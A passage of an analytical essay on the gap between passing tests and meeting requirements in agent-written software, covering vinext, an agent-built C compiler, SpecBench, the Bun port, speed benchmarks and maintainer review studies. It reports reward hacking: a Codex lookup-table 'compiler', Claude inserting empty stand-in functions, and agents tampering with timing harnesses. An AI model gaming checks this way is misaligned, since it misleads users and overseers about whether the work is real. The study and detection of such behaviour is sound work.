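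Next.js decodes the address once and gives every stage the same result. Pedhapati and Jaiswal observe that each layer in vinext was correct by itself, but the layers interpreted the address differently. Separate tests of the middleware and the router could therefore both have passed.

Of the four gaps, this fault best fits the one where a requirement is stated but untested. The purpose of middleware is clear enough, and a login check doesn't serve it if an attacker can skip the check by respelling the address. But as with the surname search, the suite lacked the hostile input that would have exposed the fault, in this case a single request with a twice-encoded address. A more general test would generate thousands of odd addresses and check that the middleware and the router received the same one each time. This follows Meyer's recommendation to start from a general rule, here one about all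 addresses, and derive as many tests from it as needed.

Some of the other flaws could be exploited without a trick. By default, vinext did not run middleware for addresses under `/api`, where sites commonly serve data to other programs, although Next.js does. A site that relied on a single login check in middleware would have left that data open. An ordinary functional test could have caught the difference.

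### A test that Cloudflare did not copy

The auditors blame the faults described so far on tests that nobody had written, but another fault arose even though Next.js had a relevant test. Sanglé-Ferrière (2026) describes it in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass*, written for Cubic, which sells code scanning and ran its own agents on vinext for 24 hours.

Next.js 16 lets developers put access checks in a file named `proxy.ts`. With vinext, a check written as a function named `proxy` worked during development, but the production version silently ignored it. A site owner could see the check block unauthorized visitors in development, then publish the site without that protection.

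Next.js has a directory of tests for what happens when a middleware file lacks the function that the framework expects. A framework that fails safely would stop with an error instead of continuing without the check that the file was meant to perform. According to Sanglé-Ferrière, Cloudflare had not copied these tests because it chose tests by feature and already counted middleware as covered by other tests. He says all 1,700 unit tests came from Next.js, while Faulkner says only that the suite included some Next.js tests, so it is unclear what share Cloudflare copied.

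Martin's thought experiment assumes a complete backup of the tests, so this failure does not refute him, but it shows how easily a team can wrongly believe its tests are complete. A list of features with tests beside each would have shown middleware as done. Sanglé-Ferrière adds that Next.js 16 came out after most models' training data ended, so the model could not have filled this gap from its training data.

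### Protective behaviour that nobody wrote down

Louis Nyffenegger, in an essay for the security training company PentesterLab (2026), treats the caching rule as typical of mature software. Old code contains odd conditions, strict defaults and checks that seem redundant. Many were added after an attack or a failure on a live site. He calls them scars, and says users notice them only when they are gone. He takes the story of the caching rule from Hacktron, so the essay doesn't confirm it independently.

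Nyffenegger's other example, which does not depend on Hacktron, is the package `url-parse`. It offered developers a smaller, simpler way to parse web addresses and grew to millions of downloads a week. In under two years, people reported six vulnerabilities in it, each exploiting an odd form of address that older, more complicated code already handled. He says anyone who rewrites software from scratch faces this problem, with or without an AI agent.

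He recommends reading the security advisories for the original software and turning each into a test for the rewrite. This takes little work compared with the damage a missed case can do, and it would recover much of what the original's developers learned from attacks. It would miss lessons from unpublished incidents, and the caching rule may be one of those lessons.

But the original software still follows its unwritten rules, so a team can also test a rewrite by sending the same requests to both versions and comparing the responses. Nyffenegger suggests comparing the code in a similar way. Next.js would have given Alice and Bob different profiles whether or not anyone had documented why. However, someone has to think of sending requests from two users. Many differences between the versions will be harmless, so a test that demanded identical responses would be too strict. It would also require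 the rewrite to reproduce the original's mistakes.

The caching rule is awkward for both sides of the dispute about tests. Martin's argument depends on a suite that describes everything, and if Hacktron is right, even the large suite Next.js had built up over years did not include this rule. Meyer could reply that a specification generalises. Someone who knew about neither the cache nor the shared object could have written "No visitor may receive data that belongs to another visitor's login", which covers both. But a specification compiled from the Next.js documentation would also have missed the rule, and writing the general sentence would not by itself have exposed either fault. Faulkner, or the agents that wrote the tests, could have used it to see that every feature handling logins needed a test with two users.

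### Fixes and present status

Cloudflare began patching after Vercel's reports. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say they sent their reports through three channels and received no acknowledgement on GitHub, where Cloudflare keeps the code, or on HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting service. They saw the issues fixed on GitHub but do not say which fix addressed which finding. Cubic submitted a fix for the ignored access check. Further patches followed, and then a plan to check more than 365 directories of Next.js tests, file by file, for anything else that was missing.

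Vinext reached its first beta in July 2026, about 20 weeks after the announcement. ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1* took this as a sign that Cloudflare intended it for production use, not just as an experiment. It also reported that Next.js was faster than vinext from a cold start, which the build-time figures in the announcement do not measure.

By mid-September, the project's description of itself, reproduced in Best of JS's *vinext*, was more cautious than the launch article. It says vinext is "not yet a drop-in replacement" for every site but people can use it in production "with caution", and it recommends OpenNext, an older alternative, to anyone who wants the safer option. Humans now review changes before they enter the project, but the test suite is still the "primary quality gate". The description repeats the test counts from February, so it does not show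 how many tests Cloudflare has added since.

It also warns that vinext may not yet reproduce some undocumented Next.js behaviour. Before switching, developers can run a command that scans their site for known compatibility problems, but it can't report a missing protection that nobody has identified.

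## Compilers and runtimes built by agents against test suites

Cloudflare built vinext with only part of the Next.js test suite, so its failures don't show what agents can do with a fuller one. A C compiler, which translates C programs into processor instructions, is a better trial because compiler developers have large public suites of C programs with known correct results. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how agents had written a C compiler against such suites. The compiler passed nearly all the tests, but the programs it produced were inefficient.

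### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini asked for an optimising compiler, written from scratch, that was compatible with GCC (a widely used free compiler) and could compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel without internet access. Each ran in an endless loop, claiming a task, changing the shared code and merging its work with the others'. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000 in model fees.

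Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around them, because an agent with a faulty test "will solve the wrong problem". He collected compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make mistakes. Compiling the kernel is a single huge task, so all sixteen agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. He got around this by using GCC as a reference, with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had compiled, and different agents could look for it in different files.

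The finished compiler passed 99 percent of the tests in most suites, including GCC's own "torture" suite. It built a working Linux kernel for three processor families and compiled the databases PostgreSQL and Redis, though not every project Carlini tried. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

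But even with all its optimisations turned on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations turned off. Carlini gives no timings, so the size of the difference is unclear. Efficiency was a stated requirement, since he had asked for an optimising compiler, specified an internal representation suited to optimisation, and put one agent in charge of efficient output. He describes many checks of correctness but none of how fast the compiled programs ran, so efficiency was apparently not tested.

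A speed test might not have been enough. Carlini says he tried hard to fix several of the compiler's limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes often broke existing functionality. Late in the project he set up a system that tested each change to keep it from breaking working code, but such a system doesn't make a good change easier to write.

One non-functional requirement, code size, did have a strict test. On x86 processors, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. The compiler could produce correct 16-bit code, but the result took up more than 60 kilobytes, and the agents could not shrink it enough. GCC therefore compiles this code instead, which Carlini openly calls cheating. Nobody could overlook the excess size because the kernel enforces the limit, but there was no such limit on how slow the compiled code could be.

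### Why correct code can be slow

A typical compiler test compiles a short program, runs it and compares its output with the expected output. Suppose the program adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and prints 500500. One compiler keeps the running total in a register, a storage slot inside the processor. Another writes the total to memory after every addition and reads it back before the next. A third replaces the loop with the formula n(n + 1)/2. All three compiled programs print 500500, so all three compilers pass the test.

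Nobody would notice the difference over a thousand additions, just as nobody noticed the slow duplicate finder on a file of ten records. In a database that runs similar loops billions of times a day, the difference could require many more servers. Tests often have a time limit, but only to stop programs that hang, so the limit is usually far too long to catch slow code.

Correctness tests can even discourage optimisation. Every optimisation rewrites the program and may change its result by mistake, so an agent that only has to pass correctness tests risks a failure and gains nothing by adding an optimisation.

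### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how well passing a visible test suite predicts the rest of a program's behaviour. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel, for which the researchers' own solutions have about 1,500 and 110,000 lines respectively. The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a visible suite averaging 59 tests. The researchers then grade the program with hidden tests, averaging 93 per task.

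The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden ones combine them. For example, one visible database test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The hidden tests are meant to require nothing beyond the specification. The benchmark's main measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

Every model scored close to 100 percent on the visible tests. On the hidden tests, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Every other model also scored lower on the hidden tests, including GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's Codex and several cheaper models in a third agent, OpenCode. The gap tended to be smaller for models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points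 on tasks over 25,000 lines, although task size was only weakly correlated with the gap (R² = 0.21).

In the most extreme case, Codex wrote a C "compiler" that looked up stored outputs instead of compiling programs. Codex ran the visible test programs through the GCC already installed on the machine and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. When given a program, the "compiler" hashed its text, looked up the hash in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Even adding a comment to a visible test program would probably have exposed the trick, because the program's hash would no longer match the stored one.

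Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. AIDE, a search program built by some of the same researchers, chose between the versions by visible score and so selected the table. The selection method was therefore partly at fault, and a person who accepted whichever version passed the most tests would have made the same choice.

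### Exploiting a weak test and missing a need

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap "reward hacking", meaning the agent raised its score without doing what the user wanted. The lookup table fits this description, but they found such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each database feature, and the pieces could not pass information to each other. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

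They also added harder combined tests to the visible suite. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points. A more complete suite seems to help when an agent can do the work and lacks only a test showing that something is missing.

They then ran their C tests on Carlini's compiler. The agents that built it had never seen these tests, so they could not have exploited them. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected. For example, it accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, and a variable defined twice in the same scope. The torture suite only checks that valid programs give the right results.

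The paper's account of how the compiler was built doesn't match Carlini's. The paper says that the compiler had 186,000 lines and that Claude wrote it under continuous human supervision, entirely against the torture suite. Carlini describes agents working without active human intervention, against several suites and real programs. He planned to let Claude keep adding to the code, which may explain the line count. These differences don't affect the test results, but they weaken the paper's claim that close human guidance leaves the same kind of gap.

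Codex had been told in writing to build a compiler, so its lookup table violated a stated requirement. Almost any hidden test would have helped, but better wording would not have. Carlini had asked for compatibility with GCC, which rejects invalid programs, so the agents' compiler also violated a stated requirement by accepting them. But those agents had built a real compiler, and nothing suggests that they were trying to get around a test.

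If a customer never mentioned speed, an agent could, without gaming the tests, deliver a compiler that handles every valid and invalid program correctly but produces slow code. This compiler would pass both the visible tests and hidden tests drawn from the specification, like those in SpecBench.

### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in this caused crashes and memory leaks, which his team kept fixing one at a time. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude translate the whole program into Rust in May 2026 to prevent these faults. The port was meant to meet a quality requirement, reliability, without changing what Bun does. Anthropic, which makes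 Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was reporting on his employer's model.

The original had 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated it file by file in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. They worked from the original code, and Sumner told them to keep its structure. They also had the team's complete test suite, which on Linux ran 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. The suite already covered some non-functional requirements, with tests for memory leaks and for running out of network connections. Sumner merged the port after every test passed on all six platforms and he confirmed that none were being skipped.

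In addition to using the test suite, Sumner had two more copies of Claude review each change. They saw only the change and assumed it was wrong. One found code that freed memory another library was still using. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude exploited the request by replacing some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which do compile. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the stand-ins stopped within hours.

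After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and began testing every parser in Bun day and night with generated input, which led to about 15 proposed fixes after 100 billion runs. Sumner measured memory use by building the same 60-module project 2,000 times in one process. The last Zig version used 6,745 megabytes by the end, and the Rust version used 609. For the speed tests, he named the machine, the measuring tools and the workloads. A simple web server went from 169,600 to 177,700 requests a second, and the other tests showed gains of 2 to 5 percent. The server figures are averages of three rounds with no measure of spread, so a single gain of this size could be noise, but all eight workloads improved.

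One test gave Bun a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep and required an error message, because the old version would otherwise have run out of space and crashed. The Rust port failed the test because it needed less space and could read the file. The test was too strict, since its purpose was to prevent a crash and the port did not crash.

### What the Bun suite missed

By 8 July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the port introduced, and Sumner says the team has fixed them all. One came from an internal check that also added a file to a list Bun needs for updating pages during development. Rust removes this kind of check from release builds, so those builds no longer added the file, while debug builds still behaved correctly.

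Another fault came from a temporary value left in the port, which cut the number of long file names it could store from about 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. The only record of the need for a high limit was a number in the old code, and evidently no test stored enough names to expose the fault.

Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, two months before its general release. Sumner reports that median start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) independently confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

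The general release followed on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) claims that it uses up to 35 percent less memory than version 1.3 and passes 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the runtime that Bun is meant to replace. Some of these gains over version 1.3 come from months of other work. On 10 October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for another 166 issues, but that total covers the whole product and is not a count of porting mistakes.

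The port seems to have succeeded on compatibility, memory and probably speed, although most of the evidence comes from the team itself. The evidence for reliability is good but incomplete, because about 4 percent of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't check everything.

The tests and benchmarks provide less evidence of how well people can maintain the project. Sumner thinks the new code feels much like the old code to his team. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written days before the release, Piirainen, a user, complains of repeatedly missed dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests. By his count, Bun's main bot had made 15,800 changes in the preceding month, and Sumner had made 790.

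### Turning speed into a testable requirement

A testable speed requirement specifies a workload, a machine, a statistic that summarises repeated measurements, and a threshold. The table shows these for Sumner's web server comparison, the performance benchmark GSO, and a hypothetical requirement for the Claude C compiler.

| | Bun's web server comparison | GSO | A possible compiler requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
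| Workload | servers that return a short greeting | scripts based on real uses of a program | a fixed set of queries on SQLite, built with the new compiler |
| Machine | a named Intel processor, running Linux | one type of Google Cloud machine | a named x86 machine with no other work |
| Statistic | mean of three rounds | harmonic mean of speed-ups over several tests | median time over 20 runs |
| Threshold | none | 95 percent of a human expert's speed | no slower than GCC with optimisation off |

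Without a threshold, Sumner could not have used his figures to decide whether to reject the port. The threshold in the last column is very lenient by the standards of working compilers, but going by Carlini's description, his compiler would probably still have failed it.

The workload is the easiest part to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues' SpecBench paper includes an earlier study in which agents optimised small pieces of code for graphics processors. In 73.8 percent of cases, the optimised code ran faster by itself but either failed or gave no speedup when used to train a whole AI model. Timing the whole training run would have taken longer, but it would have measured how long a user waits.

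Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, took 102 real improvements that expert programmers had made to ten open-source projects. An agent gets the code from before the improvement and a script that runs slowly, and has to make the script faster without changing what the program does. For each test i, the benchmark divides the time of the expert's version by the time of the agent's:

sᵢ = T(expert, i) / T(agent, i)

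It combines the n results in a harmonic mean:

S = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The agent succeeds if S is at least 0.95 and its program passes the correctness checks. Using the harmonic mean prevents an agent from making up for a large slowdown on one test with a huge speed-up on another. If one test runs 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the harmonic mean of the speed-ups (1,000 and 0.1) is about 0.2, while the geometric mean is 10.

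These results show that passing a correctness test is weak evidence of speed. In 2025, the best model, Claude 4.0, produced a correct program on 70 percent of tasks but reached the speed threshold on fewer than 5 percent. GSO (2025) later reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25 percent, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1 percent and GPT-5.5 at 40.2 percent in July 2026.

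*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, gives partial credit by dividing the agent's speed-up by the expert's on 498 tasks. If the expert made a program five times faster and the agent made it 1.2 times faster, the agent scores 1.2/5 = 0.24. An agent that changed nothing would still score 1/5 = 0.2, so a low score can overstate what the agent achieved. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score in the paper's tests, at 0.225. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page listed a score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3, reported by the model's developer.

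To make such small differences meaningful, Ma and colleagues reserved processor cores for each run and kept only tasks where the expert's gain was more than twice the standard deviation of the measurements. Repeated evaluations then differed by less than half a percent. Both benchmarks set their standard by what an expert achieved. The firm with the duplicate finder would still have to set its own threshold, because its clerks need an answer within ten seconds regardless of how fast an expert could make the program.

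### Faked speed-ups

Agents can also exploit a precise speed test. According to Epoch AI's *GSO* page, the benchmark's prompt tells agents to keep the program functionally equivalent and not to optimise only for the inputs in the script. Yet Shetty and Jain (2025) found models tampering with the measuring system, tailoring code to the tests and removing features to save time. Like the lookup-table compiler, these programs violated requirements the agent had been given.

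The strict threshold filters out many crude tricks, but *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* still reports such hacks at a rate of 1 to 5 percent. When a program passes, GPT-5 now compares it several times with the expert's version and the tests, and a majority vote decides whether the gain is genuine. The GSO leaderboard shows the adjusted scores beside the ordinary ones. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) also combines hidden correctness tests with an audit of the agent's steps, because some of the largest speed-ups its researchers saw came from shortcuts.

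Developers seldom measure so carefully in ordinary projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a comparison of pull requests meant to improve performance. Agents described some validation in 45.7 percent of their 324 pull requests, and humans did so in 63.6 percent of their 83. Validation need not include timing the code. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found few actual measurements in either group, and argues that agents should aim higher than current human practice.

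## What project maintainers reject after the tests pass

In an open-source project, a change that passes the tests usually still needs approval from a maintainer, who reads the pull request and either merges it or asks for changes. Maintainers know things the tests may not check, such as which functions the project already has and which other programs depend on an interface. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a test suite leaves out by showing maintainers changes that passed it and counting how many they reject.

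### A blind review of 296 pull requests

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published such a study in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues (mostly bug reports and feature requests) from twelve open-source projects. The benchmark gives an agent an issue and the project's code from before the fix, then checks the agent's solution with hidden tests from the project's own fix. AI companies have regularly cited their scores on this benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

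METR hired four active maintainers to review 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for 95 issues. Two of the maintainers were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one was from the documentation tool Sphinx and one was from the testing tool pytest. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

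Maintainers reviewed the 31 failures to check whether the tests had rejected valid patches (sets of code changes). They found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. The true rate of wrong rejections may be higher, because the 31 were not a random sample and OpenAI has found tests in the same benchmark that reject valid solutions for lacking a function with a particular name.

The maintainer accepted each pull request or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They knew some patches came from humans, but METR didn't tell them which.

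*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared how often real projects merged changes to the files that configure servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9 percent of human pull requests, 76.3 percent of those by agents that disclosed themselves and 87.4 percent of those by agents that did not. These rates differ partly because agents and humans work in different projects. Within the same project, and allowing for size, tool and month, disclosed agents' merge rate was 10.4 percentage points below the human rate, and undisclosed agents' was 4.0 points below it. Reviewers may be harsher on work they know to be an agent's, or the work of disclosed agents may be worse.

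METR's blinding was imperfect because a maintainer could have recognised a patch that the project had already merged, or guessed from a patch's style that an AI had written it.

### Adjusting for disagreement among reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the 47 human patches, although their own projects had merged every one of them. They did not think the rest were bad, since on average they rated the human patches 90 percent of the way to being ready. METR attributes part of this to subjective judgement about the last details, and adjusts the agents' results by dividing by the human rate:

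adjusted rate = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 0.50, or 50 percent. Suppose half the patches are as good as the human ones, which maintainers accept 68 percent of the time, and the other half are useless. Maintainers would then accept 34 percent of all the patches, and dividing by 0.68 gives back the 50 percent that were as good as the human ones. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

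METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. The adjusted acceptance rate was, on average, 24.2 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The gap is about nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Without the adjustment for disagreement, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 percent of issues and that maintainers accepted the patches for about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected about 60 percent of the patches that had passed, or about 40 percent after the adjustment. METR puts the adjusted figure at "roughly half".

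The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR treats the 68 percent as exact. With a sample of 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55 to 81 percent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varies by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap may reflect that person's strictness.

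METR also estimated that, from older models to newer ones, test scores rose by 9.6 points a year more than the acceptance rate did. If that is right, models are improving faster at passing tests than at satisfying maintainers. But the standard error is 5.5, and the result depends on which data are included. With only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone it reverses. METR calls the result suggestive.

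### Unstated standards and weak tests

The maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests for three main reasons: the patch did not properly solve the problem in the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor. Each is a different way that a patch can pass the tests without meeting the project's needs.

If a patch passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem described in the issue, the tests were weak, and a better test based on that description could have caught the fault. Tests were also missing where a patch broke other code. The issue may not have mentioned that code, but developers generally expect a fix to leave the rest of the program working.

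Rejections for code quality are different because the patch may do everything the issue describes. The maintainer objects that the code is verbose or departs from the project's standards, which bug reports seldom mention. More tests of behaviour would not catch these problems. The standards may be written in a contributor guide or visible in the surrounding code, but the agent has to find them and realise that they apply.

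The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. Subtracting 24 points from a new model's test score therefore can't predict its acceptance rate.

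An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), describes such faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time. Researchers at METR, not the projects' maintainers, read 15 of its pull requests and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one still had a functional fault. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole job.

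One of these tasks was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's function gave the same results as the human one and passed 26 test cases. But it counted the characters with new code although the project already had a function for that, and it added type checks that the project didn't need. This is a smaller case of the problem seen in the duplicate finder's twelve copies of one rule. Such additions may build up into a serious problem as agents keep extending the same code.

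The 2025 tasks were much bigger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. The rise from no acceptable patches to some therefore does not measure progress.

### Limits of the study and newer models

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor would normally revise a pull request after the maintainer's comments, and many of the faults METR's reviewers found look easy to correct. METR does not claim that agents cannot meet the standard, and thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the problems.

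The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader, but they could not run the tests or formatting checks themselves. This could have made them harsher or more lenient. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which clearly favoured the agents, since all four passing patches in the 2025 study would have needed tests added.

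The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. According to The Decoder, co-author Joel Becker said that even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. He may be right, but the study's trend result, which is weak, does not show the gap closing.

The closest later test is FrontierCode, a benchmark published in June 2026 by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers helped build it, each spending over 40 hours on the tasks (AI Beat, 2026). For each task, a maintainer wrote criteria covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tests, scope, tidiness and code quality. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the hardest subset, at 13.4 percent. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) concludes that maintainers would reject 86.6 percent of its pull requests, but that can only apply to the hardest tasks.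 Unlike the blind review, the benchmark grades patches against criteria written in advance. It suggests that maintainers can put much of their standard into words with 40 hours of work.

### Telling the agent what the reviewer wants

If agents fail review because nobody told them the standard, telling them should help. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by turning comments from real code reviews into requirements with their own tests.

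One comment came from Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor wanted to omit certain extra fields from the library's output under some conditions. The first version worked, but it changed a public format. A reviewer pointed out that this would break programs written for the old format and proposed an additional parameter instead, which the contributor adopted. The first version would pass a functional test that checks whether the right fields disappear, but it would fail a test that checks whether code written for the old format still runs.

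To build the benchmark, He and colleagues had a language model extract explicit demands from review comments on merged pull requests. They kept a demand only if a program could fix the reported problem while violating it, and if a separate test could detect the violation. An agent then looked for a suitable place in another project, introduced a bug there and wrote a functional test that the original code passed and the faulty code failed. It also wrote a test for the reviewer's demand and two sample repairs. One repair had to pass only the functional test and the other had to pass both, which showed that the tests measured different things and that a repair could satisfy both. People inspected every task that passed the automatic checks.

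The benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 Python projects. In one task, a program that exports data must give an error for types of data it can't handle, and the reviewer wants the error message to name the type. About half the tasks involve demands about errors. Most of these demands describe behaviour, so they are functional requirements, although reviewers raised them after the first version already worked. The benchmark excludes comments about naming, formatting and documentation, so it doesn't test what happens when an agent learns of a project's standards on those matters, which accounted for many of the faults in the 2025 study.

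Each of four models attempted every task twice, once with the reviewer's demand in the instructions and once without it. The models never saw the tests. The table shows how many repairs passed the functional tests and how many passed both kinds of test. The counts for attempts without the demand are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Model | Demand left out: functional / joint | Demand stated: functional / joint |
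|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 229 / 125 | 227 / 160 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 217 / 110 | 187 / 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 212 / 115 | 202 / 130 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 / 10 | 28 / 13 |
| All four | 706 / 360 | 644 / 423 |

When the instructions omitted the requirement, 346 of the agent's 706 working repairs (49 percent) violated it. Stating the requirement in plain words reduced the share to 34.3 percent (221 of 644).

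The drop from 346 violations to 221 also makes the benefit look larger than it was. Of the 125 difference, 63 correspond to additional repairs that passed both tests and 62 to a fall in the number of repairs that worked at all. Farinha's security requirements had a similar side effect. Farinha and colleagues suggest that an extra requirement makes the repair harder and may steer an agent away from a simpler repair that works.

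GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, lost almost no functional correctness and gained 35 joint passes. The other models gained between 3 and 15. Each task was run only once per condition, so chance could explain these smaller gains.

Some demands were harder to meet than others. Of the working repairs by the three stronger models, 74 to 82 percent complied when the demand was to keep a missing value distinct from an empty one, but only 46 to 63 percent complied when it was to cover related cases beyond the reported one. A rule about empty values applies at an identifiable place in the code, whereas a model has to find the related cases before it can cover them.

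He et al. chose only tasks where a natural repair could violate the demand, and they used artificial bugs, so the 49 percent is not an estimate of how often agents ignore reviewers' wishes in ordinary work. The comparison between the two conditions does not have this problem because both used the same tasks.

### Security patches that stop the crash

Security bugs have an unusually clear functional test. Reports often include a proof of concept, an input that crashes the program, and a patch passes if that input no longer crashes it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compared this test with the tests maintainers wrote for their own fixes.

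The three Northwestern University researchers collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C or C++, Go and Rust. They included a bug only if the developers who fixed it had also added or substantially changed a test. Such tests often check more than the crash. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, an earlier paper from the same group, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) pointed out that these tests can also reflect where the root cause is and how best to fix it.

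In the programming language PHP, the `range()` function produces a series of values between two endpoints. A bug made it treat some pairs as two pieces of text when only one was text, and it crashed when it tried to read the other. PHP's developers corrected the check for text. A more defensive patch would instead reject any pair that reached the crashing line unless both endpoints were text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')` and treat the text '0' as a number. The defensive patch turns this call into an error, which only the developers' new test detects.

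Le and colleagues gave three generations of Claude the bug reports and each project's build and test instructions, but not the crashing input or the new tests.

| Model | Crash stopped | Older tests passed | Developers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the projects' older tests, so those tests were little help in identifying the 33.

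From the oldest model to the newest, the share passing the new tests rose by 16.9 percentage points and the share stopping the crash rose by 12.5. These figures, from Le and colleagues, do not support their claim that the rate for the new tests improved much more slowly than the rate for stopping crashes. The gap between the two rates was 33.9 points for the oldest model, 36.6 for the next and 29.5 for the newest, so it has narrowed a little but is still large.

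Showing an agent the crashing input mostly improved its score on that input. For the 62 bugs in Go, giving Claude Sonnet 4.0 a short program that triggered the bug raised the share of crashes it stopped from 69.4 to 95.2 percent. Its pass rate on the developers' tests rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 percent.

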